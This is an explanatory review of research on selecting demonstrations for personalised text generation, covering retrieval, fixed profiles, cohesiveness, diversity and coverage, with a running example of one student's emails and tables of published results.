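Retrieved texts show what a user wrote but not what is distinctive about it. In *Improving RAG for Personalization with Author Features and Contrastive Examples*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2025) added to the prompt a sentence or two of facts about the user, such as the user's ten most frequent words or grammatical patterns. They also added a few texts by other people, picked at random from the writing of the authors least similar to the user, as measured by embeddings.

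They tested several open models and reported results for the best, Gemma 2 27B. The baseline prompt already included 50 of the user's own texts for headlines and tweets, and seven for the titles of scholarly papers. The table shows the single-word overlap between the generated text and the real text, using the best combination of additions for each task.

| Task | Retrieval alone | With additions | Relative gain |
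|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines | 0.214 | 0.228 | 6.5% |
| Titles of scholarly papers | 0.475 | 0.483 | 1.7% |
| Rewording tweets | 0.437 | 0.501 | 14.6% |

All the best combinations included texts by three other authors, and using texts by five worked less well. Numerical facts were less useful than words and sometimes did harm. For example, when given an author's average sentiment score, the model tended to write something far too positive or too negative.

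The gains may overstate the improvement in style. A model given an author's favourite words can raise its word overlap just by using them. The model may also have learned about subject matter from the contrasting texts. These texts were the most helpful single addition for scholarly titles, whose authors, as Yazan and colleagues point out, work in very different fields. If Ruth compared her emails with an economist's, the clearest difference would be in subject matter, such as her mentions of freezers.

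A better contrast to the user's email would be another person's email written for the same purpose, or the model's own generic attempt. TICL adds the model's attempts to the prompt with explanations of how they differ from the user's text, whereas Yazan and colleagues left the model to infer the differences.

### A fixed set or a fresh one for each request

Demonstrations can be chosen for their similarity to the request only if they can change with each request. The alternative is to use the same set every time. Yoon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Personas Match Retrieval on Classification but Not Regression*, compared retrieval with a fixed profile of about 250 tokens. The profile contained a summary of the user's preferences, a few fixed examples and some short rules. A model with about 7 billion parameters built it by predicting the user's past choices and rewriting the profile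 to correct its mistakes, keeping the new version only if it predicted those choices at least as well as the old one.

The researchers tested 200 users on each of two tasks. One was to sort a news article into whichever of 15 categories the user would choose. The other was to predict the user's rating of a product, from one to five, from the text of their review.

| In the prompt | Tokens per request | News categories: accuracy | Ratings: average error |
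|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0 | 64.5% | 0.500 |
| Fixed profile | 250 | 74.5% | 0.455 |
| Three retrieved examples | 300 | 76.0% | 0.290 |
| Five retrieved examples | 500 | 76.5% | 0.285 |
| Twenty retrieved examples | 2,000 | 79.0% | 0.250 |
| The user's whole history | 18,800 | 71.5% | 0.280 |

For news categories, the profile's results did not differ significantly from those of three or five retrieved examples, though with 200 users the test could easily miss a difference of a few points. For ratings, retrieval was far better. Removing the rules from the profile did the most damage to the categories, while removing the examples did the most damage to the ratings. Yoon and colleagues conclude that a short description can convey how a user sorts things but not how harshly the user grades. Ruth's choice between formal and casual resembles sorting, and the exact warmth of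 an email may be more like a rating, but this is only an analogy. The study also didn't compare a fixed set of plain examples with a retrieved set of the same size, which is the choice she faces.

Giving a model the whole history worked less well for categories than giving it five well-matched examples, and used nearly 40 times as many tokens. In few-shot alignment, though, the options hardly differ in the resources they use. Four emails take up about the same space whether Ruth picked them last month or a program picked them a second ago, and searching a pool of eight takes almost no compute.

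Predictability is a stronger argument for a fixed set. Ruth can read four emails once, try them on a few requests and learn how the drafts tend to go wrong. With retrieval, a small change in wording can change the demonstrations. If she writes her supervisor's name instead of "my supervisor", BM25 may no longer find emails 4 and 5, and the draft could change tone for no reason she can see. She can check the retrieved emails before the model writes, but then she is choosing by hand again.

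Once an adapter is trained, its demonstrations can't be swapped to suit a new request. Retraining with DITTO would take about 15 minutes per email, and keeping separate adapters for formal and casual emails would divide an already tiny pool of demonstrations. For training, Ruth would therefore have to choose demonstrations that suit all the emails she expects to write, not just the request to her supervisor.

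## Cohesiveness: how alike the demonstrations are to one another

If Ruth trains once on a set of emails, or pastes the same set into every prompt, the set can't be similar to every request she will make. But she can check how alike the emails are to one another before she has any request in mind. Most of the evidence on this concerns real people's writing, so it is more direct than evidence from questions with right answers. There is little of it, and the two main results seem to conflict. In a training experiment, authors with more cohesive demonstrations gained more. In a prompting experiment, choosing all the demonstrations from one topic made the drafts much harder to recognise as the author's.

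### Topic, style and preference

Demonstrations are cohesive in topic if they are about the same things, in style if the user wrote them in the same way, and in preference if they show the user wanting the same thing. The usual measure for k demonstrations with embeddings d₁ to d_k is the average cosine similarity over all pairs:

cohesiveness = [2 / (k(k − 1))] × Σ cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)

The sum counts each pair once, so four emails make six pairs and seven make 21. The score measures similarity in topic if the embedding captures meaning, and similarity in style if it captures style. The two scores can differ a lot, as two sets from Ruth's pool show.

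| Emails | Topics | Tone | Cohesive in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5, 6 | Lab freezer, thesis chapter, meeting with supervisor, research placement | Two casual, two formal | Topic |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | Pizza, a film, lab freezer, thesis chapter | All casual | Style |

Cohesiveness in preference is harder to see. Emails 1 and 8, about pizza and a broken heater, differ in topic and tone, but Ruth gets to the point in the first sentence of both. All eight of her emails are perfectly cohesive in that preference, though an embedding might not capture it at all.

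An average also doesn't show whether a set splits into groups. Suppose a set contains two casual emails and two formal ones, with a style similarity of 0.9 between emails of the same kind and 0.3 between emails of different kinds. The average over the six pairs is (2 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.3) / 6 = 0.5. Four emails that all have a similarity of 0.5 to one another have the same average, although they don't fall into two groups. Ruth should therefore look at the six similarities as well as their average.

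Demonstrations can be too cohesive. If they are alike in every way, they can't show which of their shared features Ruth cares about, just as more emails to friends about films couldn't separate the three hypotheses about her.

### Separating style from topic

Researchers often build style embeddings by training a model to recognise whether two texts have the same author, but the model can succeed partly by learning what each author writes about. Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, tried to prevent this by taking texts by different authors from the same conversation, so that topic was less useful for telling the authors apart.

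Training an embedding on conversations to control for content only partly worked. *Authorship identification under domain shift* (2023), a survey, reports a test of whether an embedding places a text nearer to one with the same style or to one with the same content. An embedding trained without any control for content placed it nearer to the text with the same style 24% of the time. The embedding trained on conversations did so 42% of the time, so it still matched texts by content more often than by style.

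Style embeddings capture a good deal of style. When researchers retrained one on Amazon reviews with the content words masked, its score for recognising authors (maximum 1) fell only from 0.831 to 0.786. *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023) also attributes the success of such embeddings largely to style, but warns that topic alone may identify an author who writes about only a few subjects.

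This matters for emails 3 to 6 because they probably share words such as "lab" and "supervisor", so a style embedding might rate them as more alike in style than they are. Ruth can catch such an error by reading the four short emails, but a researcher scoring hundreds of sets can't check them all by reading.

### The correlation in DITTO's appendix

In a short appendix, Shaikh and colleagues report having a language model score the cohesiveness of each author's demonstrations from 1 to 5. They compared these scores with how much better DITTO did for each author than putting the demonstrations in the prompt. The linear correlation was 0.42, so the scores accounted for about 18% (0.42 squared) of the variation in DITTO's gain.

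It isn't clear what kind of cohesiveness the model scored. The scoring prompts came from *Concept Induction* (Lam, Teoh and colleagues, 2024), which presents a system for finding patterns in large collections of text. Its published scoring prompt gives a model several texts and one named pattern, such as "advocates for a cause". For each text, the model chooses one of five answers, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". This rates each text separately, not how alike the texts are, so Shaikh and colleagues must have adapted the prompt, but they don't say which pattern they used or whether it concerned topic, style or both.

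The original prompt is about as reliable as a human rater. Lam and colleagues measured agreement on four patterns in political posts, using a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The system scored 0.63 with one human rater and 0.645 with another, and the two humans scored 0.64 with each other. These figures don't show how well a model can rate the cohesiveness of seven emails, which is a different judgment.

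The appendix also doesn't give the number of authors, and the uncertainty depends heavily on it. A standard way to find the range of plausible correlations is to convert r to

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

which has a standard error of about 1 / √(n − 3) for n authors. For r = 0.42, z is 0.448. Going 1.96 standard errors either way and converting back gives a 95% confidence interval.

| Authors | 95% interval for the correlation |
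|---|---|
| 10 | −0.29 to 0.83 |
| 20 | −0.03 to 0.73 |
| 40 | 0.12 to 0.65 |

The main experiments had 20 authors, and most of the follow-up tests used only the ten students. Both intervals include zero, so the result is compatible with either no relationship or a strong one. A correlation of 0.42 would need about 23 authors to be statistically significant.

### Other explanations for the correlation

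Even a precise correlation wouldn't show that Ruth should pick a cohesive set. Shaikh and colleagues compared different writers, each with one randomly drawn set, and never compared a more cohesive set with a less cohesive one from the same writer. Some people write in much the same way every time, so any set drawn from their texts will be cohesive, and DITTO may do well for them because their style is easy to learn. If that explains the correlation, it wouldn't help Ruth choose among one writer's emails.

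If the correlation covered all 20 authors, it also mixed students with journalists. DITTO's average lead over prompting the same Mistral model was 25 points for the students and 42 for the journalists. Journalists often keep to one beat and follow a house style, so their sets of demonstrations probably scored higher on cohesiveness too. These differences between the groups could produce a positive correlation even if cohesiveness made no difference within either group.

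If it covered only the students, it is probably weak evidence about topic. The students in the collection wrote about the same six controversial topics, and Shaikh and colleagues kept only emails and blog posts, so a student with 12 texts probably had one of each per topic. Any seven of these texts cover at least four topics, and only one to three of their 21 pairs share a topic. The students' sets would therefore have differed little in topical cohesiveness, and any differences in the scores probably came from style or from the mix of emails and blog posts.

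There is also a problem with the outcome, DITTO's gain over prompting. The gain is DITTO's result minus prompting's, so it rises if DITTO does better or if prompting does worse. Suppose DITTO wins 70% of its comparisons with either a loose or a cohesive set, while prompting wins 50% with the loose set and 35% with the cohesive one. The gain then rises from 20 points to 35, although DITTO hasn't improved.

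Across the ten students, the published win rates varied less for DITTO (a standard deviation of about 7 points) than for prompting GPT-4 (10) or prompting Mistral (15). For one student, DITTO won 69% of its comparisons and prompting Mistral won 76%. For another, DITTO won 79% and prompting Mistral won 26%. DITTO's gain over prompting was 60 points larger for the second student, and 50 of those points came from prompting's lower win rate. The methods competed against one another, so their win rates aren't independent, but the correlation may reflect when prompting fails as much as when training works.

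### One adapter for each sub-style

Based on this correlation, Shaikh and colleagues suggest that a program could divide a large collection of someone's writing into sub-styles and train a separate DITTO adapter on each. They did not test this idea. With Ruth's pool, the program would train one adapter on her four casual emails and another on her four formal ones.

Splitting the pool leaves fewer demonstrations for each adapter, but the loss might be small. When Shaikh and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations, seven gave a win rate only about 3% higher than three. The system would also have to pick the right adapter for each request. In a test on coding problems, the researchers showed a general model the demonstrations and asked it whether the specialised model suited the new task. The general model made no mistakes, but telling code from prose is easy. Ruth doesn't mention tone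 in her one-line request for a reference, so a model would have to infer that a favour calls for the formal adapter.

The closest test of the idea is in *From Profiles to Steering Vectors*, which also divides one user's writing into clusters. It groups the writing by the words in the prompts, so the clusters reflect topic or situation more than style. The method builds one steering vector for each cluster and another from the user's whole history. A steering vector is a list of numbers added to the model's internal signals to push the output in some direction. The researchers removed each kind of vector in turn and used ROUGE-L to measure how much Llama 3 8B's output overlapped with the user's real text.

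| Vectors used | News headlines | Titles of scholarly papers |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.164 | 0.430 |
| Whole history only | 0.155 | 0.410 |
| Clusters only | 0.138 | 0.390 |

The cluster vectors helped a little, and the vector for the whole history helped more. This mildly supports treating a user's situations separately, provided that something also captures what they have in common, such as Ruth's direct openings. The test doesn't isolate the effect of clustering, because removing the cluster vectors also removed the comparison with other users' writing that went into them. However, letting the data determine the number of clusters worked better than fixing it in advance, which suggests that the grouping itself mattered.

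*CARD* clusters similar users and trains one adapter for each cluster. It then learns how each person differs from the group by comparing the person's real text with the group adapter's output. This helps when each user has little data, but it doesn't separate one person's formal emails from their casual ones.

### Examples from a single topic

The evidence against topical cohesiveness comes from *Catch Me If You Can?*, by Wang and colleagues. Its tests of how to choose examples used 160 of the study's 400 authors: 30 journalists, 30 Enron employees writing work emails, 50 Reddit users and 50 bloggers. For each of ten test texts per author, the study gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick a summary of the text and five of the author's other texts, and asked for a new version in the author's style.

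In the standard condition, the five examples were chosen at random. In the topic condition, a program sorted each author's writing into topics, and all five examples came from the same topic as the text to be written. The table shows how often an authorship program put the true author among its top five guesses, averaged over the three models.

| Type of writing | Five random examples | Five examples on the request's topic |
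|---|---|---|
| News | 89.72% | 81.05% |
| Work emails | 69.33% | 36.00% |
| Reddit posts | 35.43% | 16.63% |
| Blog posts | 43.93% | 22.13% |

For everything except news, matching the topic cut the rate roughly in half. By this measure, five examples on the matching topic were hardly better than none. In the study's main experiment, models that saw no examples scored 27% to 29% on emails, about 19% on Reddit posts and 16% to 20% on blogs. The comparison is rough, because those figures come from more authors and a slightly different group of models.

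Success at authorship verification also fell, from 95% to 81% for emails and from 68% to 53% for Reddit posts.

A third measure, how often a draft was closer to its own author's profile than to other authors' profiles, barely changed. Wang and colleagues built each profile from countable features, such as the use of certain kinds of words and sentence patterns.

| Type of writing | Five random examples | Five examples on the request's topic |
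|---|---|---|
| News | 60.11% | 61.00% |
| Work emails | 72.11% | 70.00% |
| Reddit posts | 71.80% | 69.33% |
| Blog posts | 82.67% | 82.65% |

The researchers suggest that examples from one topic show less of an author's stylistic range, so the model misses what is distinctive. If that fully explained the result, the profiles should have suffered too. Another possibility is that random examples introduce other subjects the author often writes about. If a model has seen Ruth's emails about freezers and pizza, it might mention the lab or Friday in a draft about something else. An authorship program trained on her writing would count such mentions as evidence that she wrote the draft, even though its style was no closer to hers. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation, but their authorship programs rely on content as well as style.

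The measures also barely changed between two random examples and ten, which is evidence against lost variety being the main cause. Ten random emails normally cover more topics and moods than two, so if the authorship program's success rate depended on that variety, it should have risen with the number of examples.

### Cohesiveness or closeness to the request?

Wang and colleagues' topic condition made the five examples more like one another and also more like the text to be written, so either change, or both, could have halved the success rate. They could have separated the two by taking all five examples from a single topic other than the request's. Those examples would have been just as cohesive but less like the request. If the success rate had still fallen by half, cohesiveness would have been the likely cause.

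By contrast, *From Profiles to Steering Vectors* found that five examples retrieved for their similarity to the request beat five random ones on all four tasks, both in word overlap and in ratings by a GPT-5 judge. For titles of scholarly papers, the judge's average rating rose from 1.27 to 1.47 out of 5. But the model, Llama 3 8B, made poor use of examples of any kind. Its ROUGE-L score for titles was 0.388 with no examples, 0.194 with retrieved ones and 0.138 with random ones. Retrieved examples only lowered the score less than random ones did, which isn't a strong reason to choose examples by topic.

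The measures differ as well. A draft scores higher on word overlap when it uses the right subject matter, which examples on the same topic can supply. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, every draft started from a summary, so the examples had less to add about content and mattered more for the author's voice. Ruth's request is only one line, so she would have to supply more of the content herself or rely on the examples for it.

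### Examples of the same length

Demonstrations can also be alike in length. In another condition, Wang and colleagues chose the five texts closest in length to the one the model had to write. This had almost the opposite effect of matching the topic.

| Type of writing | Author in top five: random | Author in top five: same length | Closer to the author's profile: random | Closer to the author's profile: same length |
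|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 89.72% | 90.16% | 60.11% | 57.89% |
| Work emails | 69.33% | 71.44% | 72.11% | 61.22% |
| Reddit posts | 35.43% | 35.60% | 71.80% | 56.60% |
| Blog posts | 43.93% | 43.03% | 82.67% | 68.60% |

When the examples were all the same length, authorship attribution hardly changed, but the match with the author's profile fell by 11 to 15 points for everything except news. Wang and colleagues suggest that texts of the same length show less of the natural variation in a person's style. A detector of machine-written text classified more Reddit posts as human-written (51.5%, up from 10.9%) but fewer emails (23.7%, down from 36.8%).

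Matching topic looks harmful and matching length harmless if judged by attribution alone, but the profiles alone support the opposite conclusion. Neither measure is the author's own opinion, and the study had no large-scale human evaluation. A set of only two-line emails could still be a mistake for Ruth, because it gives the model no example of how she organises a longer message.

### Cohesive preferences

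Stronger evidence for cohesiveness comes from demonstrations that express opinions. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) steered models towards the views of groups, such as people in one country or supporters of one US party. Their demonstrations were mostly survey questions with the group's answers, and the model had to predict the group's answers to new questions.

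One method measures cohesiveness without embeddings. Here, a set of answers is coherent if a language model can predict each answer well from all the others. For example, if people in a country favour higher taxes on the rich, they may also want the government to reduce inequality. The method uses no human answers. It starts with random answers, changes them one at a time, and searches for the set that the model can predict best as a whole.

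A second version of each set tested whether coherence itself mattered. It had the same questions and the same share of correct answers, to within half a percentage point, but its answers were changed at random until the set was less coherent. With Llama 3.1 70B, the coherent sets scored about eight points higher on each of two collections of survey questions. On the questions comparing countries, the incoherent sets did no better than a prompt with no examples. The coherent sets also did better, by smaller margins, on two other tasks, choosing between replies for people with different tastes and writing answers that reflect a political group's views.

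Unlike the DITTO correlation, this difference can't be explained by topic, because Mahbub and colleagues changed the sets on purpose and kept the questions the same. But the comparison tests cohesiveness in preference, and incoherent answers to survey questions are close to contradictions. It doesn't show that demonstrations need to be alike in topic or tone. The sets also described groups and often had 20 or more demonstrations.

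This measure of coherence also depends on what the model has already learned. A set of answers will seem more coherent if it fits a familiar type of person than if it is an unusual combination. The method helped with Democrats and Republicans but brought no significant gain for Independents, whose views are harder to predict from one another. It didn't help with Nigeria or Russia either, and results for Brazil got worse. If Ruth chose the emails that a model could best predict from one another, she might get the set that made her sound most like a typical doctoral student.

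### Whether the findings conflict

The DITTO correlation and the topic experiment probably concern different kinds of cohesiveness, different ways of using demonstrations and different outcomes. If they differ in even one of these respects, they don't contradict each other.

Wang and colleagues varied topic. Shaikh and colleagues don't say what their scores measured, but if they used only the students, topic could hardly have varied. A set with a consistent style and varied topics, such as Ruth's emails 1 to 4, would then fit both results. The shared style would be easy to learn, and the variety of topics would help a model distinguish style from subject. Work on general alignment offers some support for treating style as more important than topic. URIAL's examples answered unrelated questions in a consistent style and worked well, and Hua, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *RIDE*, try to improve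 alignment by restyling the examples in the prompt.

Whether the demonstrations are used for training or placed in a prompt could also matter. In DITTO's main comparisons, both texts answer the same prompt, so their shared topic mostly cancels out. When the demonstrations are in a prompt, nothing cancels the topic, and the model may treat it as part of what the user wants. A set of emails about a single topic would therefore do less harm in DITTO's second stage than in a prompt. DITTO's first stage only imitates the demonstrations, so the topic doesn't cancel out there. This is an inference from how the method works, and nobody has tested it.

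The results could even have the same cause. If cohesive sets hurt prompting, as the topic experiment suggests, DITTO's lead over prompting would be larger for authors with cohesive sets, even if DITTO gained nothing from them. This is also an inference, and it requires the scores to have reflected topic at least partly, which is more plausible if the journalists were included. Shaikh and colleagues could check it with data they already have by correlating the cohesiveness scores separately with DITTO's and prompting's win rates.

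### An experiment that would decide

A better experiment would vary topical and stylistic cohesiveness separately for each author, so that every author serves as their own comparison. Each author would need four sets of demonstrations, all the same size.

| | One topic | Several topics |
|---|---|---|
| **One style** | Formal emails about a placement | Formal emails about a placement, a heater, a refund and a visa |
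| **Several styles** | Formal and casual emails about a placement | Formal and casual emails about all four |

Researchers would put each set in a prompt and also train on it, then report the results for each method, not just the difference between them. They would test each set on requests inside and outside its topic and style, because otherwise the more cohesive sets would also be closer to the requests, as they were in the experiment by Wang and colleagues. The writers being imitated should judge the drafts, since the automatic measures disagree about what counts as a good imitation.

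Ruth's pool is too small to fill the table, but DITTO's collection contains suitable writing. The students in it wrote about six topics in six genres, including emails, essays, blog posts and online chats. A set could contain one student's emails on several topics, or the same student's writing on one topic in several genres. Genre is only a rough substitute for style, because everyone writes chats differently from essays, but using it would allow a first test without collecting new data.

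The number of authors would matter more than the number of drafts from each. Suppose the difference in win rate between an author's two sets has a standard deviation of 15 points across authors. Detecting an average difference of 10 points four times out of five would then take about 18 authors, and detecting a difference of 5 points would take about 70. An experiment with the 21 students could therefore detect a large effect but would probably miss a modest one.

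If sets in one style turned out to work best, Ruth could use her four formal emails as demonstrations for the reference request, even though one of them is about a heater. If style made no difference and sets did worse only when they kept to a single topic, she could mix formal and casual emails, as long as they weren't all about the university.

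## Diversity and coverage

Emails written in one style can still differ in other ways, and choosing varied ones avoids filling the demonstration set with near-duplicates. Researchers have tried to do this by selecting for diversity or for coverage. Nearly all the evidence comes from tasks with right answers, and most of the models tested date from 2024.

### How diversity and coverage differ

Diversity is the reverse of cohesiveness. With embeddings, it is usually 1 minus the average similarity between the demonstrations, so it doesn't depend on the request. Coverage is the share of the features the request needs that appear somewhere in the set:

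coverage = (needed features found in at least one demonstration) / (needed features)

Suppose Ruth's request for a reference needs four features: a message to her supervisor, a placement, a favour and a formal tone. Emails 1, 2, 7 and 8 are very diverse. They go to lab mates, an old friend, a conference organiser and a landlord, about four unrelated things, in two tones. But they cover only two of the features, because none is to her supervisor or about a placement. Emails 5 and 6 are much less diverse, since both are formal requests, but together they cover all four.

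### Mixing similarity and diversity

Nearest-neighbour selection can't detect near-duplicates, but a mixed rule can, because it also considers the demonstrations already chosen. It gives candidate c the score

α × cos(c, request) + (1 − α) × [1 − average cos(c, each demonstration already chosen)]

where α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight on similarity to the request. The rule picks the most similar candidate, rescores the rest, picks the highest scorer, and continues until the set is full.

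Suppose Ruth wants three demonstrations from emails 2, 4, 5 and 6, with these invented similarities:

| Candidate | To the request | To email 5 | To email 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (supervisor, moving a meeting) | 0.80 | – | 0.40 |
| 4 (supervisor, thesis chapter) | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 6 (professor, placement) | 0.70 | 0.40 | – |
| 2 (old friend, film) | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Nearest-neighbour selection picks emails 5, 4 and 6. The mixed rule also starts with email 5, but with α = 1/2 its later picks differ.

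| Candidate | Score for second place | Score for third place |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | ½ × 0.78 + ½ × 0.10 = 0.44 | ½ × 0.78 + ½ × 0.30 = 0.54 |
| 6 | ½ × 0.70 + ½ × 0.60 = 0.65 | already chosen |
| 2 | ½ × 0.20 + ½ × 0.90 = 0.55 | ½ × 0.20 + ½ × 0.90 = 0.55 |

Email 6 takes second place because email 4 is very similar to email 5, and the rule is meant to avoid such repetition. But third place goes to the slangy email about a film, which scores well only because it is unlike everything else. With α = 0.6, email 4 would take third place instead, by 0.59 to 0.48. A small change in α can therefore determine whether an irrelevant email is selected.

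A close variant, maximal marginal relevance, subtracts the candidate's similarity to the nearest demonstration already chosen, rather than its average similarity to all of them. *Exploring the Role of Diversity in Example Selection for In-Context Learning* (Kapuriya, Kaushik and colleagues, 2025) tested it on four classification datasets with three small models and two measures of similarity. It beat selection by similarity alone in 15 of the 24 combinations, tied in two and did worse in seven. It mostly helped when α was at least 0.5 and the prompt had seven or more examples, but Ruth plans to use fewer than seven.

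### Where diversity helped

*The Role of Diversity in In-Context Learning for Large Language Models* (Xiao, Zhao and Huang, 2025) compared four methods on models from the Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral families. The methods were random choice, nearest neighbours, the mixed rule with α = 1/2, and selection from a diverse core. The last method first picks 100 candidates that are as unlike one another as possible, then takes the nearest neighbours from among them. With a pool of eight emails, the core would include all of them, so the method would be the same as nearest-neighbour selection.

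The table shows the percentage of correct answers from Llama 3.1 8B with four examples. In GeoQuery, the model must turn a question about geography into a database query, and in SQuAD, it must answer a question about a passage.

| Method | Film reviews | Common sense | Maths | GeoQuery | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 91.31 | 71.15 | 82.24 | 12.50 | 75.95 |
| Nearest neighbours | 94.13 | 72.54 | 81.99 | 62.79 | 73.51 |
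| Diverse core | 91.50 | 71.17 | 82.14 | 33.79 | 75.66 |
| Mixed rule | 92.75 | 72.57 | 81.74 | 71.14 | 73.28 |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that diversity helps more on harder tasks, but these figures only partly support that. Nearest neighbours did best on film reviews, an easy task, and the mixed rule gained more than eight points on GeoQuery. On maths, though, all four methods were within half a point of one another. On SQuAD, the mixed rule did no better than nearest neighbours, and random choice beat both.

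Examples have to supply different things for GeoQuery and SQuAD. A GeoQuery answer combines several pieces of a query language that the model can barely use, so the examples must be similar enough to the request to contain the right pieces and varied enough to contain all of them. The mixed rule's advantage was about 11 points on questions that a fine-tuned model couldn't answer without examples, and 5 points on those it could.

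On SQuAD, the model could already read a passage and mainly had to learn the answer format. Its accuracy rose from 42% with no examples to 69% with one random example. Any example shows the format, so choosing similar ones could add little, and it may have done harm by drawing attention to irrelevant details. When the researchers cut text unrelated to the answers from the passages, accuracy rose by about 2.5 points with nearest neighbours and 1.2 with random examples, which halved random choice's lead.

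An email used as an example of style has a lot in common with those passages. Most of its words are about its subject, such as pizza or a heater, so choosing emails by similarity tends to select more emails on the same subject.

The weight on diversity made little difference outside GeoQuery. Xiao and colleagues compared high and low values of α on six other datasets, using two smaller models. On average, scores were 0.4 points higher with less diversity on film reviews, and 0.4 to 0.5 points higher with more diversity on the two reading tasks. The benefits on GeoQuery and on a set of science questions didn't shrink much in larger models, up to 70 billion parameters.

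### Examples from a different source

Nearest neighbours can lose their advantage when the pool contains nothing close to the request. Llama 3.1 8B judged film reviews 1.5 points more accurately with nearest neighbours than with the mixed rule when the examples came from the same collection of reviews. With shopping reviews as examples, the mixed rule was ahead by 0.1 points.

The researchers also gave four models difficult maths problems, with four or eight examples from either the same collection or an easier one. These are the averages of each method's eight results. Xiao and colleagues report averages a third higher, apparently because they divided each total by six instead of eight.

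| Method | Examples from the same collection | Examples from an easier collection |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.4% | 47.6% |
| Nearest neighbours | 48.7% | 47.3% |
| Diverse core | 46.7% | 48.2% |
| Mixed rule | 48.7% | 47.3% |

With examples from the easier collection, the diverse core went from two points behind nearest neighbours to one point ahead. When every candidate is far from the request, the nearest one may be only superficially close, so choosing for variety sacrifices less. If Ruth had to write a eulogy, for example, none of her eight emails would be close, and ranking them by similarity would mean little. The differences are small, however, and the mixed rule gained nothing.

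### Why variety can help even with full coverage

Xiao and colleagues explain the benefits with a simple model of learning. Each demonstration is a list of features that are present or absent, and its output is the sum of the weights of the features present. The learner isn't given the weights. It finds the weights that fit the demonstrations and whose squares have the smallest sum, then uses them to predict the output for the request. Small networks trained on problems like this behave in much the same way.

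Suppose a request needs features a and b, while c and d are incidental. Each feature has a true value of 1, so the correct output is 2 for the request and for any demonstration with two features. The table shows what the learner concludes from three pairs of demonstrations.

| Features of the two demonstrations | Learned weights of a, b, c, d | Prediction for the request |
|---|---|---|
| a and c; a and d | 4/3, 0, 2/3, 2/3 | 1.33 |
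| a and c; b and c | 2/3, 2/3, 4/3, 0 | 1.33 |
| a and c; b and d | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 |

The pair in the top row lacks coverage because neither demonstration contains b. The pair in the middle row covers both needed features, but the prediction is still wrong because the learner assigns part of their effect to c, which both demonstrations share. In the bottom row, the incidental features differ between the demonstrations, and the prediction is right.

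The researchers proved general versions of both effects for sets of two demonstrations. In the coverage example, the mixed rule beats nearest neighbours on average for any α between 0 and 1. In the example where both methods already cover everything, the guarantee holds only if diversity has a small weight. The proofs assume known features and a linear learner, so they show how variety could help a language model, but not that it does.

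### Choosing for coverage

Coverage can also be the direct aim. Kweon, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning*, describe a method called TopicK. A small network estimates which topics a question needs and which topics each candidate covers. The researchers also estimate how well the main model knows each topic, from its accuracy on related questions without any examples. Leaving out a smaller term for ordinary similarity, a candidate's score is

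Σ (need for the topic / model's knowledge of it) × (coverage with the candidate − coverage without it)

where the sum runs over all topics. A candidate earns nothing for a topic that the set already covers, and little for one the model knows well.

For a test question about the name for organisms that mainly eat plants, TopicK first chose an example about carnivores. Omnivores and herbivores were then about equally relevant, but the model had less knowledge of herbivores, so TopicK chose an example about them next.

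With eight examples in the prompt, TopicK raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 65.6% with nearest neighbours to 68.6% on common-sense questions, and from 67.9% to 70.2% on medical ones. It also beat nearest neighbours on Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. To test how much counting new coverage helped, Kweon and colleagues removed it and scored each candidate separately. The accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on the medical questions then fell from 41.8% to 40.1%, close to the 39.8% it reached with nearest neighbours.

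Another approach is to choose demonstrations that together cover the words of the request. For each word, the program finds the best match in any of the demonstrations, then averages the match scores over the whole request. Emails 4 and 5 both match "supervisor" in Ruth's request, so the second of them adds little, while emails 5 and 6 together match both "supervisor" and "placement". A demonstration never adds more to a set than it would to a smaller part of that set, so a greedy search always reaches at least 63% of the best possible score.

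*Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents* (Gupta, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested this on an agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps. The agent ran on GPT-4o and did everyday jobs in simulated apps, such as sending emails and making payments. Its demonstrations were full records of tasks it had already solved. The 168 test tasks came in groups of three versions of the same job.

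| Demonstrations in the prompt | Tasks completed | Groups with all three completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 15.2% |
| Two at random | 58.9% | 33.9% |
| Two nearest by cosine similarity | 63.7% | 44.6% |
| Two best word matches, scored separately | 64.9% | 50.0% |
| Two best word matches, scored as a set | 65.8% | 53.6% |

Including demonstrations helped most, and choosing relevant ones helped further. Scoring them as a set instead of separately added only 0.9 points, or one or two tasks, and produced two more complete groups. A set-based method can improve only a little on a ranking when there are two places to fill, and the same would be true of Ruth's four places.

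### Measuring diversity inside the model

Embeddings usually come from a separate model, so two examples that look different to it may have much the same effect on the model that writes the answer. In *Affinity and Diversity*, Kato, Cho and colleagues (2025) instead measured both properties inside Llama 3 8B. A language model contains many attention heads, parts that let one word draw on information from earlier words. The researchers found the head that drew most strongly on the correct labels in the examples when the model was about to answer. They defined affinity as the average cosine similarity between that head's internal signals for the request and for the examples' labels, and diversity as the variance among the signals for the labels.

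In one study, researchers tested random sets of 2 to 16 examples on ten classification datasets. Sets with higher affinity generally had higher accuracy. Diversity also predicted accuracy on nearly all the datasets, but the researchers measured this by how well a flexible curve fitted the results. Such a curve can fit a fall in accuracy as well as a rise, so a good fit doesn't show that more diversity is better. Existing selection methods tended to raise affinity and had a less clear effect on diversity.

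Kato and colleagues did not build a selection method from these measures. Building one for Ruth's emails would require access to the model's internal signals and a substitute for the labels, since an email has no single word that serves as its answer.

### A set that represents the whole pool

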